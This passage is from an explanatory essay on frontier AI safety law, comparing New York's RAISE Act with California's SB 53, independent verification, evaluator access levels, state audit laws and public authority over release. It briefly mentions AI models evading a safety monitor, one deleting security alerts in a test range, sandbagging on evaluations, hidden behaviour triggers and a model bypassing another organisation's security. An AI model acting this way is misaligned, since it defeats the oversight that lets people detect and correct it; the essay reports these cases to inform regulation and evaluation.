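New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, was designed separately from California's SB 53 but ended up close to it. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, she complained that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Her amendments, signed in March 2026, adopted much of SB 53's wording. The differences below come from the amending bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

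| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | Describes how the developer "approaches" each topic | Describes "in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days of discovery | Within 72 hours of determining, or having good reason to believe, that an incident occurred |
| Summaries of internal-use risk | Every three months, or on a reasonable schedule the developer specifies | Every three months, or on a reasonable schedule the regulator agrees to |
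| Registration | None | Disclosure statement, renewed at least every two years, and a share of the regulator's costs |
| Special whistleblower protection | Yes | No |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Regulator's power to add duties | Very limited | May add reporting and publication requirements |

Under the registration rule, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement. This looks a little like a licence, but the statement only has to identify the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts. The company doesn't have to show that the model is safe, and the regulator doesn't approve it.

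The last row of the table matters more. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can write rules to implement the law and can consider requiring more information, such as details of what happened after an incident. If companies' frameworks turn out to be empty, the office can begin to address the problem without new legislation. California's legislators removed the attorney general's power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covers, and the state's Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions. New York's faster incident reports are useful too, but the state copied California's narrow definition of an incident, so a case like the Hugging Face hack might fall outside its law as well.

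### Trust first, verify later

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) give the fullest defence of the reasoning behind both laws in *Trust but Verify*, a November report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They describe an "evidence dilemma" in which legislators who act before they understand the risks may lock in rules that don't work, but if they wait, society may suffer serious harm in the meantime. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by producing evidence. Companies hold much of the technical knowledge, so they design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it. Government bodies get powers to check the companies' claims.

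This argument accepts much of the case for developer judgement, including the claim that the science is moving too fast for detailed rules, but it holds that the company owes the public an account of its procedure. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues write that SB 53 should not be the final chapter. One of them has since joined Anthropic, and another now works for the Office of Emergency Services, which administers part of the law. Their report comes from people close to the arrangement it supports, though that doesn't make its reasoning wrong.

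According to the report, California must still decide which companies the law should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be, and how officials should sort through information about incidents. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues also want the state to build up its capacity for evaluation, make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI systems that fully automate AI research. The level of detail in frameworks matters because a duty to comply with a framework may mean very little if a company can make it as general as it likes.

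SB 53 still relies much more on trust than on verification. Officials can read incident reports and confidential summaries, hear from whistleblowers, and go to court, but the law doesn't empower them to rerun a test or inspect a company's records before a release. A draft required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement. California has since passed two laws on AI auditors, both signed in September 2026, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

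### The advantage of being vague

A law that enforces rules companies write for themselves gives them a reason to write vague ones. A specific promise is more useful to the public, but it exposes the company to more legal risk. Suppose one developer promises to withhold any model that solves more than half of a named set of cyber challenges until outside testers have failed to defeat its safeguards. Another promises to weigh all relevant evidence and apply appropriate safeguards. If both release a risky model, the state can quickly check whether the first broke its promise, but it would struggle to prove that the second did.

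Anthropic once had a three-month testing deadline, and its staff finished one round three days late. If a framework under SB 53 had contained that deadline, the delay could have been a violation, though presumably a minor one. Anthropic had scientific reasons to stop naming the deciding tests in its policy, and SB 53 may have played no part. But the law gives developers a legal reason to do the same, even if they could be more specific.

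Companies can also keep their more ambitious promises out of the document that covers their legal duties. OpenAI already has one framework for those duties and another that goes beyond them, and Anthropic also has a separate compliance document. If a court treated only the compliance document as the binding framework, a company could break a promise in its other document without penalty, unless it had also misled the public about how it managed catastrophic risk.

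A framework that omitted the company's approach to thresholds would not meet the statute's list of requirements, and the attorney general could sue over it. But the law sets no minimum level of detail beyond that, and New York's "in detail" will have little effect until a regulator or a court decides how much detail is enough.

Demanding precision everywhere would be a mistake, though. Fuller warned that false clarity can do more damage than honest vagueness. If a law had required a numerical pass mark for Anthropic's quick biological tests, the rule would have been clear, but it would have relied on tests that couldn't settle whether the risk was high. A better law would at least make companies explain why they cannot be more precise and what evidence would change their decision. SB 53 requires a company to justify changes to its framework, but not vagueness in the original version.

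### What disclosure can teach

Supporters reply that weak rules are worth accepting if they lead to better ones later. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. Once every large developer has to publish its thresholds and results, outsiders can compare them. A regulator might notice that one company tests for a danger that the others ignore, or that two companies draw opposite conclusions from the same test. Legislators could then specifically require the better practice, with some confidence that it is feasible.

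Politics gives this reply some support, because a stricter bill binds developers only if it passes. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state and international rules up to June 2026, finds that the strictest state proposals failed, while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. Modest laws can also lead to stronger ones. Illinois followed California and New York with a similar law, but added the mandatory outside evaluation that both had dropped.

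The Hugging Face hack also led people to propose better rules. Besides Wiener's admission, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 to make developers monitor models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, including conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and expose its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. OpenAI's request for a duty that would have applied to its own accident is decent evidence that experience can improve these laws. But the lesson came from an accident that SB 53 had not required anyone to report, so it is little evidence of whether the law's own disclosures can have the same effect.

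It's too early to know. In February 2026 Wiener said he could not yet judge a law that had been in force for a month, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). In 2027 California's Office of Emergency Services will start publishing annual reports on incidents, and New York's office will follow a year later. California's reports will contain only anonymised, aggregated information, so readers won't be able to connect an incident with a particular company's framework and see whether the procedure failed. Officials will be able to learn more than the public, provided they have the staff and expertise to interpret what they receive.

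*The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) points out that state laws require developers to report incidents but don't specify what investigation must follow or what evidence the company must keep. SB 53 makes a developer keep the unredacted version of a published document for five years but has no similar rule for the test logs behind it. If a company chooses not to keep those logs, an official who wants to find out in 2028 why its tests missed a danger in 2026 may have only the company's summary to work from.

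## The case for independent verification

Supporters of independent verification think a developer's verdict deserves little weight until someone without a stake in the release has checked it. An outsider who examines the tests before the release, while the logs still exist, doesn't have to rely on what the company later chose to keep. Supporters don't think publishing more is enough, because the developer also writes what it publishes. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) quotes a study for a Virginia legislative commission that extends this doubt to outside evaluators: if they see only what the developer chooses to show them, they are "reviewing assertions with a stamp on them".

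The argument is strongest for reassuring verdicts, such as OpenAI's conclusion that six working ways around GPT-5.3-Codex's monitor need not block the launch.

The case for independent verification is mainly an argument about evidence. Kalkar and colleagues describe a verifier's findings as "evidence, not verdicts", and would leave regulators, courts, insurers and buyers to decide what follows from them. People could therefore learn from an accurate outside report what risk they face and still have no way to refuse it. Even so, outside checks would probably make releases more widely accepted. The paper cites a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll in which 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards for AI developers, even if they slowed development.

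### Three jobs for an outsider

People use "audit" and "evaluation" for at least three different jobs. One is to rerun the developer's tests or run new ones aimed at the same danger. This can expose weak elicitation, selective reporting of good runs, and faults such as the one in OpenAI's Cyber Range that let the model delete the alerts. It can't show that a low score means a low risk.

Independent reviewers also have the job of checking the reasoning that leads from the scores to the decision. They could accept every number in the GPT-5.3-Codex system card and still doubt that a severe cyberattack needs all three of the skills OpenAI tested for, or that the remaining safeguards were enough.

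An outsider can also audit whether the company followed its procedure, including whether staff ran the required tests on the version that customers received and whether the Safety Advisory Group saw the results before the chief executive signed off. An auditor can often check this from records and interviews without using the model. But Hart's objection to Fuller applies here too, since a company can pass the audit by perfectly following a reckless procedure.

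### What deeper access can catch

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't explain what that means in practice. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) propose three access levels to fill this gap. Each combines access to the model, information about it, and time.

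| Level | What the evaluator gets | Errors it can catch | Errors it may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1: black-box access, minimal information | Can query the model, including versions that rarely refuse, and read its reasoning; gets the company's statements about its own test results; at least 20 business days | Obvious weaknesses; refusals mistaken for inability | Abilities that prompting doesn't bring out; hidden triggers for bad behaviour |
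| AL2: grey-box access, substantial information | Can also train the model further on chosen data, see the probabilities behind its answers and the responses of its safety filters; gets a detailed account of the company's test methods; at least 20 business days | Abilities that appear after further training; scores distorted by chance; gaps in the filters | Behaviour that leaves traces only in the model's internal workings |
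| AL3: white-box access, comprehensive information | Can also inspect and change the model's internal states; gets full internal reports and test transcripts; more than 20 business days | Hidden abilities; deliberate underperformance; faulty or misleading internal tests | Dangers for which nobody has a good test |

At AL1, the result depends heavily on which techniques the evaluator thinks of, because nobody can try more than a tiny fraction of the possible prompts. AL2 reduces this problem by allowing further training, which can bring out an ability that prompting leaves hidden. GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, solved none of Irregular's hardest challenges, and a tester who could train it further would have a better chance of finding out whether that was a real limit. AL2 also gives evaluators the model's output probabilities, so they can measure how likely it was to give a certain answer without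 asking many times and counting.

AL3 should help most with sandbagging, where a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. However, most of the evidence for this benefit comes from models whose weights are public. Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that no outside evaluators had yet tried white-box methods on a closed commercial model. They think AL2 is already feasible for companies, while AL3 is more experimental.

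Evaluators with deeper access can also correct false alarms, since they have more time and context to rerun a test that seemed to show a dangerous ability. This gives developers a selfish reason to allow that access.

For anyone reviewing the reasoning, the information an evaluator receives matters as much as access to the model. In one evaluation, OpenAI told METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. METR could report that assurance but could not use it alone to check the results. Full internal reports would let a reviewer see whether the company chose a poor method or ignored a conflicting result. A compliance auditor needs different evidence, such as records of who approved what and interviews with staff, which the three levels barely cover.

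Practice falls furthest short on time, where even some prominent evaluations have not reached the lowest level. Under the code of practice, 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, yet Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. More recently, SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological abilities, agreed to five business days to test OpenAI's Astra but received four, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. It narrowed its assessment to fit.

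### Who chooses, who pays, who publishes

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) calls an evaluation independent if evaluators can use their own judgement and communicate their findings without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies their resources. It adds that evaluators must be able to run and repeat the tests, and to keep doing so over time. An evaluator who is free to publish anything can still hesitate if the developer can withdraw access before the next model.

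In a study of twelve African evaluation projects, evaluators who designed the tests but did not control the computing power, funding or model access had at most partial independence. The sample is small and mostly concerns other kinds of tests, but a non-profit that depends on a developer for access to an unreleased model faces a similar problem.

Independence therefore has several parts, and a reviewer can have some without the others. Supporters often cite financial auditing as a model, so the table compares it with AI evaluation part by part. The table also includes the annual audit that Illinois will require from 2028.

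| | Voluntary testing of AI models | Audit of a US public company | Illinois audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the reviewer? | The developer | A board committee of outside directors | The developer |
| Who pays? | Often the developer, though some evaluators refuse payment | The company | The developer, but not according to the result |
| Who grants access? | The developer | The company, though the auditor can withhold an opinion if evidence is missing | The developer, which must provide everything reasonably necessary |
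| Who sets the scope? | The developer and the evaluator, by negotiation | Law and public auditing standards | The statute, which relies on the developer's own framework |
| Who controls publication? | Often the developer | The auditor writes the opinion and the company must publish it | The auditor writes the report; the developer redacts and publishes it |

Financial auditors are less independent than the comparison might suggest, because their clients pay them. Enron's auditor also earned large consulting fees from Enron before the company collapsed in 2001. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which barred auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects samples of auditors' work and is supported by mandatory fees from companies.

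Financial audits get much of their credibility from public standards and from someone checking the auditor. AI evaluation has little of either. Kalkar and colleagues compare it to credit rating before the 2008 financial crisis, when a bank that didn't get the top rating for its securities from one agency could go to another. Financial auditors also have an easier task. They compare a company's accounts with its records, whereas a reviewer of dangerous capabilities has to estimate what strangers might do with a model.

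### What Illinois will audit

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) became law in July 2026. It repeats much of California's SB 53 but makes Illinois the first state to require independent audits of large frontier developers, as Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the change as a shift from transparency to verification. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The audit duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. In the final text, the duty to write and follow a framework also begins in 2028, so the first auditors may have only a short record to examine.

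The auditor checks "compliance with the requirements of this Section", which are largely the duties that SB 53 already imposes in California. The act does not require the auditor to rerun a test or judge whether a threshold is sensible, so a developer could pass the audit even if its model is dangerous.

However, the same section repeats SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which might widen the audit. To check compliance with the ban, an auditor may have to ask whether the company's evidence supported its claims, though the exemption for good-faith statements would limit that inquiry.

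The auditor must have demonstrated competence and experience of working with experts in frontier-model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result. But the developer hires the auditor, and the act doesn't set up a licensing system. Unlike Sarbanes-Oxley, it also doesn't list services that auditors may not sell to the companies they audit, and it's unclear whether a large consulting contract would count as a financial interest.

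Auditors have the right to see unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the act, along with other material they reasonably need. They must report whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material deviations and assess its internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. State officials also receive the redacted copy. A separate clause exempts unredacted copies they hold from public records requests, which implies that they may sometimes obtain one, but the act gives them no clear right to it.

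The developer may also restrict the auditor's notes and stop the auditor from copying or keeping documents. This protects secrets but makes the auditor's work hard to check later. American financial auditors must keep their working papers for seven years, partly so that inspectors can read them.

Only the state attorney general can enforce the act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). But the act gives outsiders with access to a company's records a new legal reason to check whether the company skipped a step its framework requires, and a new duty to report the omission if it is material.

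### California's approved verifiers

California has taken nearly the opposite approach. It will approve verifiers but does not require developers to use them. Governor Newsom approved SB 813 on 9 September 2026, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), which includes the final text. The law lets the state recognise outside bodies, called independent verification organisations, as qualified to assess AI systems. Applicants must demonstrate "expertise, independence, and documented methods" to the state's Government Operations Agency. Kalkar and colleagues report that would-be verifiers need the designation by 2028.

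A California State Assembly committee analysis describes an earlier version of the bill, which included a new commission on AI standards and safety. That version defined an audit as either a check of compliance with state law or an assessment against an "advanced safety standard". A verifier applying such a standard could examine a model's dangers directly, which Illinois does not require auditors to do.

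AB 1405, which also became law in September, creates a state registry of AI auditors. CIO Dive reports that the registry has standards for independence, transparency and integrity. Auditors must register by 2029. The registry covers auditors generally, while SB 813 gives special status to auditors that meet its requirements.

The Illinois and California laws might work well together. A developer could hire a California-designated verifier for its Illinois audit, which would give it a better claim that the auditor was competent. But the Illinois act doesn't require this, and a company that wanted an easy audit would have no reason to do it.

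Other legislators have tried to combine the two approaches. The FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require the largest developers to be assessed every six months by verifiers licensed through the Department of Commerce. Connecticut's pilot programme is voluntary, but companies that pass verification can use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases. This could encourage companies to take part, but it also makes a lenient verifier more valuable to them.

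### Scarce reviewers and missing standards

Critics doubt that enough qualified reviewers exist. Andrew Freedman, who leads Fathom, the non-profit that sponsored SB 813, told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. He has no obvious reason to understate the field's capacity. People with the right skills have often worked with the companies' staff, and Kalkar and colleagues worry that evaluators and developers share ideas about which risks matter. Reviewers who learned the same methods from the same colleagues may also miss the same dangers.

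Supporters reply that demand will create expertise. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* points out that the delay until 2028 gives the field about a year and a half to prepare. Kalkar and colleagues propose certifying individual evaluators and adding simulated cases to their ordinary work to see whether the evaluators catch known problems. They would also expand duties as the methods improve. This plan is sensible, but it means the least experienced auditors will conduct the earliest audits, which may concern very capable models.

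More evaluators won't help much if they arrive too late. Patricia Paskov, director of standards at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, describes a cycle in which developers test a model, fix the problems and test again before they decide on a release. On her account, outside evaluators can help improve a model as well as judge it. But an evaluator with four business days can hardly complete one round of that cycle, let alone check the fixes.

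Developers also have security concerns. Someone with deep access might learn enough to reconstruct parts of the model, and a leaked report on its safeguards could help attackers. Charnock and colleagues reply that evaluators can use many advanced methods through a controlled connection, without the weights leaving the developer's servers. Companies can also give each evaluator access only to the material they need, log what they do and keep the most sensitive documents on site. These measures are routine in other industries and seem sufficient for AL2. It is less clear whether they are enough for AL3, because some tools for protecting secrets during deeper inspection don't yet work efficiently on large models.

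The lack of an agreed standard is harder to fix. Illinois expects auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but evaluators told NPR that no standards govern how they work with AI companies or what their reports include. Several evaluation organisations have adopted AEF-1, a voluntary standard that sets minimum conditions for access, time and disclosure. It can help a reader judge whether an evaluator worked under decent conditions, but it doesn't define how much danger is acceptable.

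A compliance auditor can at least use the company's own framework as the standard. But if the framework is vague, the auditor may be able to confirm little more than that a meeting took place. Kalkar and colleagues recommend that verifiers be free to report that they had too little evidence to reach a conclusion. This would stop a company from passing an audit by withholding information and give developers a reason to write procedures that verifiers can check.

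Even with good standards, a reviewer may depend too much on the client. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that AI companies "have all the bargaining power". METR takes no payment from them, but has disclosed that its access to unreleased models and free computing power encourages it to stay on good terms with them. Some of its staff also have close personal relationships with people at AI companies. Accenture, whose evaluators are to work inside Anthropic, has a separate business relationship with Anthropic to promote its products. These ties don't prove that anyone softened a finding, but they mean that a favourable report needs checking, just as the developer's own verdict did.

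Kalkar and colleagues, some of whom work for evaluation organisations, propose requiring companies to pay into a common fund. A separate administrator would choose the verifier and pay it for completed work, whatever the result. A company could object to a verifier with a documented conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications, but could not pick a friendlier one. This would stop companies from seeking out lenient verifiers, though it wouldn't remove social ties or shared assumptions.

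The proposal goes further than financial auditing, where the mandatory fee supports the oversight board and each company still pays its own auditor. It is closer to American drug regulation, where companies' fees help pay for the government's review of their products. Unlike the drug regulator, which can keep a product off the market, a verifier under this proposal would report its findings and leave the release decision to someone else.

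## The case for public authority over release

Supporters of public authority would object to a developer making the release decision even if its tests were sound, it had published and followed its rules, and independent auditors had confirmed all this. Their reason is that most of the people exposed to the danger never agreed to let the developer decide. They want a body that answers to the public to set the limit on acceptable danger and, in some versions of the proposal, to approve each release.

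### Risk without consent

A developer can't ask permission from everyone its model might endanger. If each person exposed to a small risk could veto it, nobody could drive a car or run a chemical plant. Philosophers who study risk therefore look for conditions under which people may endanger others without asking each of them. Sven Ove Hansson proposed in 2003 that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable only as part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Driving roughly meets this condition. Pedestrians benefit from roads, drivers usually have to carry insurance and can't set their own speed limits, and both can vote for the politicians who oversee those limits.

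AI developers mostly decide for themselves how much risk a release may carry. OpenAI set the limit for GPT-5.3-Codex and judged the model against it. A model that could help attackers break into a hospital's network can also help the hospital's staff find flaws in it. The hospital may therefore gain from the release overall, but it had no part in deciding that the benefit justified the risk.

A defender of the developer can reply that companies routinely sell risky products without asking the public, and the law makes them pay if someone gets hurt. This works fairly well when victims can trace the harm and the company can afford to compensate them, but the severe harms that OpenAI's framework covers might cost more than any company could pay. Societies don't usually rely on lawsuits alone for dangers of that size. For example, the operator of a nuclear plant needs permission before starting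 the reactor.

In a 2023 editorial in *Science*, "AI safety on whose terms?", the philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson, a former head of the White House's science office, argued that no group of experts should decide alone which risks count and which values an AI system should serve. They called for a broader view of AI safety and did not propose a particular licensing scheme. Their argument applies to choices made well before the release decision, such as OpenAI's choice to limit its framework to severe harm, which excluded smaller harms. In other work, Lazar separates what power is used for and how it is used from who has the proper authority to use it. A careful developer could use its power for good purposes and in the right way, and still lack the authority to use it.

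Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, who works at Anthropic, call a similar problem the "democratic deficit" in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). They object to leaving choices about values to private standards bodies or corporate managers, but they don't think every safety standard needs democratic control. The safety standards that a private institute developed for steam boilers in 1836 raised few objections because everyone agreed that riverboat boilers shouldn't explode.

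Nobody wants an AI model to help terrorists make a biological weapon, but people who agree on that can still disagree about how much added risk is worth accepting for a model that also speeds up medical research.

Shakeel Hashim's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), published in Transformer, applied the argument to a real release. In April 2026 OpenAI offered a version of GPT-5.5 to the public and relied on safeguards to block dangerous cyber requests. Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos, a model with similar or slightly better hacking skills. The UK's AI Security Institute could not verify OpenAI's final safeguards, so the public had to take the company's word for them. Hashim objected that OpenAI had no obligation to listen to outside evaluators, though he didn't claim that GPT-5.5 was dangerous. He concluded that no frontier developer should make the final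 decision on release.

Anthropic's caution also affected outsiders. Transformer reports that central banks and intelligence agencies outside the United States worried about being left at a disadvantage, and that CISA, the American cyber defence agency, reportedly had no access to Mythos either. A private company that controls release can therefore determine who gets protection first as well as who bears the risk. Hashim concludes without saying who should decide instead.

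### What gives an institution the right to decide

*The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) offers a standard for judging the legitimacy of bodies such as the World Trade Organization, which have a lot of power but no electorate. It defines legitimacy as the right to rule, which means making rules and rewarding compliance or penalizing violations. An AI company that releases a model has a similar kind of power, because it decides how much danger other people must live with. The standard fits the company imperfectly, since releasing a model doesn't tell the public what to do.

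Their "Complex Standard" combines political consent, decent performance and openness to criticism:

- Democratic states that respect their citizens' rights must consent to the institution on a continuing basis.
- The institution must not persist in violating basic human rights. It must provide benefits that no feasible alternative would greatly exceed, and its conduct must match its stated procedures and goals.
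- Outsiders must be able to get the information they need to judge all this, and to challenge the terms on which the institution is held to account.

Buchanan and Keohane treat the performance requirements as matters of degree, so an institution can have a stronger or weaker claim to legitimacy. They are stricter about secrecy, and presume that an institution is illegitimate if it persistently withholds the information outsiders need, much as a buyer would suspect a used car whose seller refused to let a mechanic inspect it.

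They also explain why more accountability isn't always an improvement. Accountability requires a standard, information about whether someone has met it, and a way to penalise failure. The World Bank was highly accountable in this sense, but to its biggest donor countries and not to the people its policies affected. An AI company's chief executive similarly answers to a board and investors, and to some extent to customers, who can leave. The hospital can't hold the company to account in any of these ways. Stronger board oversight might improve the company's decisions, but it would not give the hospital any say in them.

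Buchanan and Keohane also allow that a flawed institution may be legitimate if no alternative is feasible, the situation without it would be grim, and it is able and willing to improve. That would support relying on developers for now, as Karnofsky does, but a company cannot credibly cite the lack of an alternative while lobbying to prevent one.

The standard is deliberately lenient because no global democracy exists that could control the World Trade Organization. Within a democratic country, however, a legislature can pass a law, so a developer that met the whole standard might still give citizens less control than they could reasonably expect.

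Government approval doesn't by itself make a release decision legitimate either. Buchanan and Keohane point out that officials exercise so much discretion that voters' influence over a particular decision can become nominal. Democratic governments also tend to neglect foreigners. American officials answer to American voters, but a model they license could help someone attack a hospital in Kenya. A public decision-maker would therefore need to give reasons that outsiders, including foreigners, can examine and challenge.

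### Three ways to divide the work

A government could require a licence before release, step in after release, or set the required outcomes and license private bodies to work out how to achieve them. Hadfield and Clark propose the third option, which they call "regulatory markets".

| | Licence before release | Intervention after release | Regulatory market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides how much risk is acceptable? | A public agency, under a law | The developer at first; a public agency if it steps in | The government, by setting outcomes |
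| Who works out the tests? | The developer or the agency | Mostly the developer | Competing private regulators |
| What happens if the agency does nothing? | The model stays off the market | The model stays on the market | Private regulators go unchecked |
| Main weakness | Slow, and demanding for the agency | May come too late | Few customers, and regulators who want to please them |

Licensing puts the burden of proof on the developer, which can't release a model unless it convinces the agency. OpenAI advocated licensing for powerful models in 2023, according to CSIS. A scheme that covered only public release would not address METR's concern about theft and misuse inside the company, so licensing might also need to cover extensive internal use, or even training.

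Intervention after release takes less work because the agency can concentrate on the cases that worry it. It works best when customers get access through the developer's servers, since the company can then restrict the model or switch it off. If the developer has published the weights, an order to withdraw the model won't remove the copies people have already downloaded.

In a regulatory market, the government requires developers to buy oversight from a licensed private regulator. These regulators can write rules, monitor companies, impose requirements and, with government authorisation, collect fines. Developers can switch between regulators, so the regulators compete on cost and efficiency. In theory they can't compete by being lenient, because they must keep showing the government that they achieve the outcomes it has set or risk losing their licence.

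Hadfield and Clark describe how this could work for biological weapons. The government would announce a date by which every frontier developer needed a contract with a licensed red-teaming company, which would attack the developer's models to find their weaknesses. A group of experts would decide which companies qualified, at first by applying a general principle, such as whether a company's methods justify "high confidence" that skilled attackers could not use a model to help non-state groups make listed toxins. The experts would judge what counted as high confidence and make the criteria more specific as they learned. Developers would no longer set the standard, and the legislature wouldn't have to write a technical test into law.

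This strengthens public authority more than the verifiers Kalkar and colleagues propose, who would only supply evidence. But much of the value judgement has moved to an appointed expert group, which would have to decide how much confidence is enough. Its members would need to explain that decision in public, or the scheme would reproduce some of the deficit it was meant to remove.

Frontier AI is also poorly suited to a market of private regulators. Hadfield and Clark warn that competition may fail if only two or three companies develop a type of AI, because each regulator needs several clients and must be at risk of losing them. They also hope that a government could oversee five or ten regulators more easily than a thousand companies, but there are far fewer than a thousand frontier developers, so oversight would become only slightly easier. The stronger reason to use private regulators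 here is that they might attract engineers and investment that a public agency couldn't.

### Europe's powers to step in

The European Union relies mainly on intervention. Its AI Act places special duties on general-purpose models trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations, and the Commission's AI Office can extend these duties to smaller models. The developer must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks. CSIS notes that the European rules cover more models than any American state law and more kinds of harm, including large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights.

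These duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents and require access to a model so that its own staff or independent experts it appoints can evaluate the model. It can order a developer to comply or, if an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, to reduce that risk. It can also restrict a model's sale, withdraw it or recall it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. However, a developer doesn't need the Commission's approval before it releases a model.

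Developers that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice can use it to show that they comply with the act. They promise to send the AI Office a Model Report by the time they put a model on the market, though in some circumstances they may send an interim version and finish the full one within 15 business days. In the report, the developer describes its risk assessment and safeguards and explains why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. The AI Office normally receives the report without redactions and keeps it confidential, while the public gets a summary at most. According to CSIS, the code also requires outside evaluation unless the model is similar to one already considered safe or the developer can't find qualified evaluators.

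Unlike California, Europe therefore has a public body that can read the developer's full reasoning and overrule it. But under the code, developers still write their own criteria for acceptable risk and apply them first. The Commission has to find a reason to intervene, often after people have started using the model, so its authority over release is mostly corrective.

### Washington's voluntary accord

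The United States briefly considered going further. After Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos in April 2026, the economic adviser Kevin Hassett said the White House was studying an order under which such models would be released only after they had "been proven safe". According to CSIS, the order that followed in June created only a voluntary scheme for companies to give the government access before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal testing body, also agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models, adding to its existing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic.

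On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a move in the other direction. The companies agreed to monitor models during training and deployment, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire outside auditors, and let an independent committee of the board review the results and ensure that problems are fixed. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised "tremendous self-policing".

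Five days later Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). The group has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and recommend what role the federal government should have in regulation. At its first meeting it asked the president's science advisers to study cybersecurity, biosecurity, and model control and accountability, according to RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026). The group will also consider how existing liability law applies to AI companies. The Federal Trade Commission is investigating several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices.

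On 3 December, the companies agreed to deadlines for the accord, CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported. They are to form their internal teams and hire auditors by the end of 2026, and to adopt minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They also aim to have a board committee review their compliance by then. These steps could produce useful evidence, but they don't set a limit on acceptable risk or give an official the power to stop a release.

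A supporter could argue that the accord is itself a public decision, since an elected president chose to let companies police themselves. That gives the arrangement more standing than if the government had ignored the issue. Still, a president who leaves the limit to the companies hasn't decided what the limit should be. Congress didn't make the choice, and people abroad had no vote in it.

Government institutes such as Britain's and CAISI can test a model, but they can't keep it off the market. Giving them that power would make their findings harder to ignore, but companies might then show them less, and the institutes now depend on companies' cooperation. A law could compel access. A government could also leave testing to the institute and give the release decision to a separate authority.

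### Would governments decide well?

Critics doubt that governments have the expertise to oversee AI releases. Hadfield and Clark share much of this doubt, and think public agencies are poorly suited to inventing new tests even if they can hire good engineers. But an agency can require the developer to supply most of the evidence, so it only needs enough expertise to judge it. Britain's institute is some evidence that a government can build a capable testing team. The crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX aircraft show what can happen when a government neglects this work. The American aviation regulator relied heavily on Boeing to certify its own systems, and Hadfield and Clark describe the regulator's oversight as "grossly underfunded and inadequate". A licence from a similarly weak AI agency could reassure the public without making it safer.

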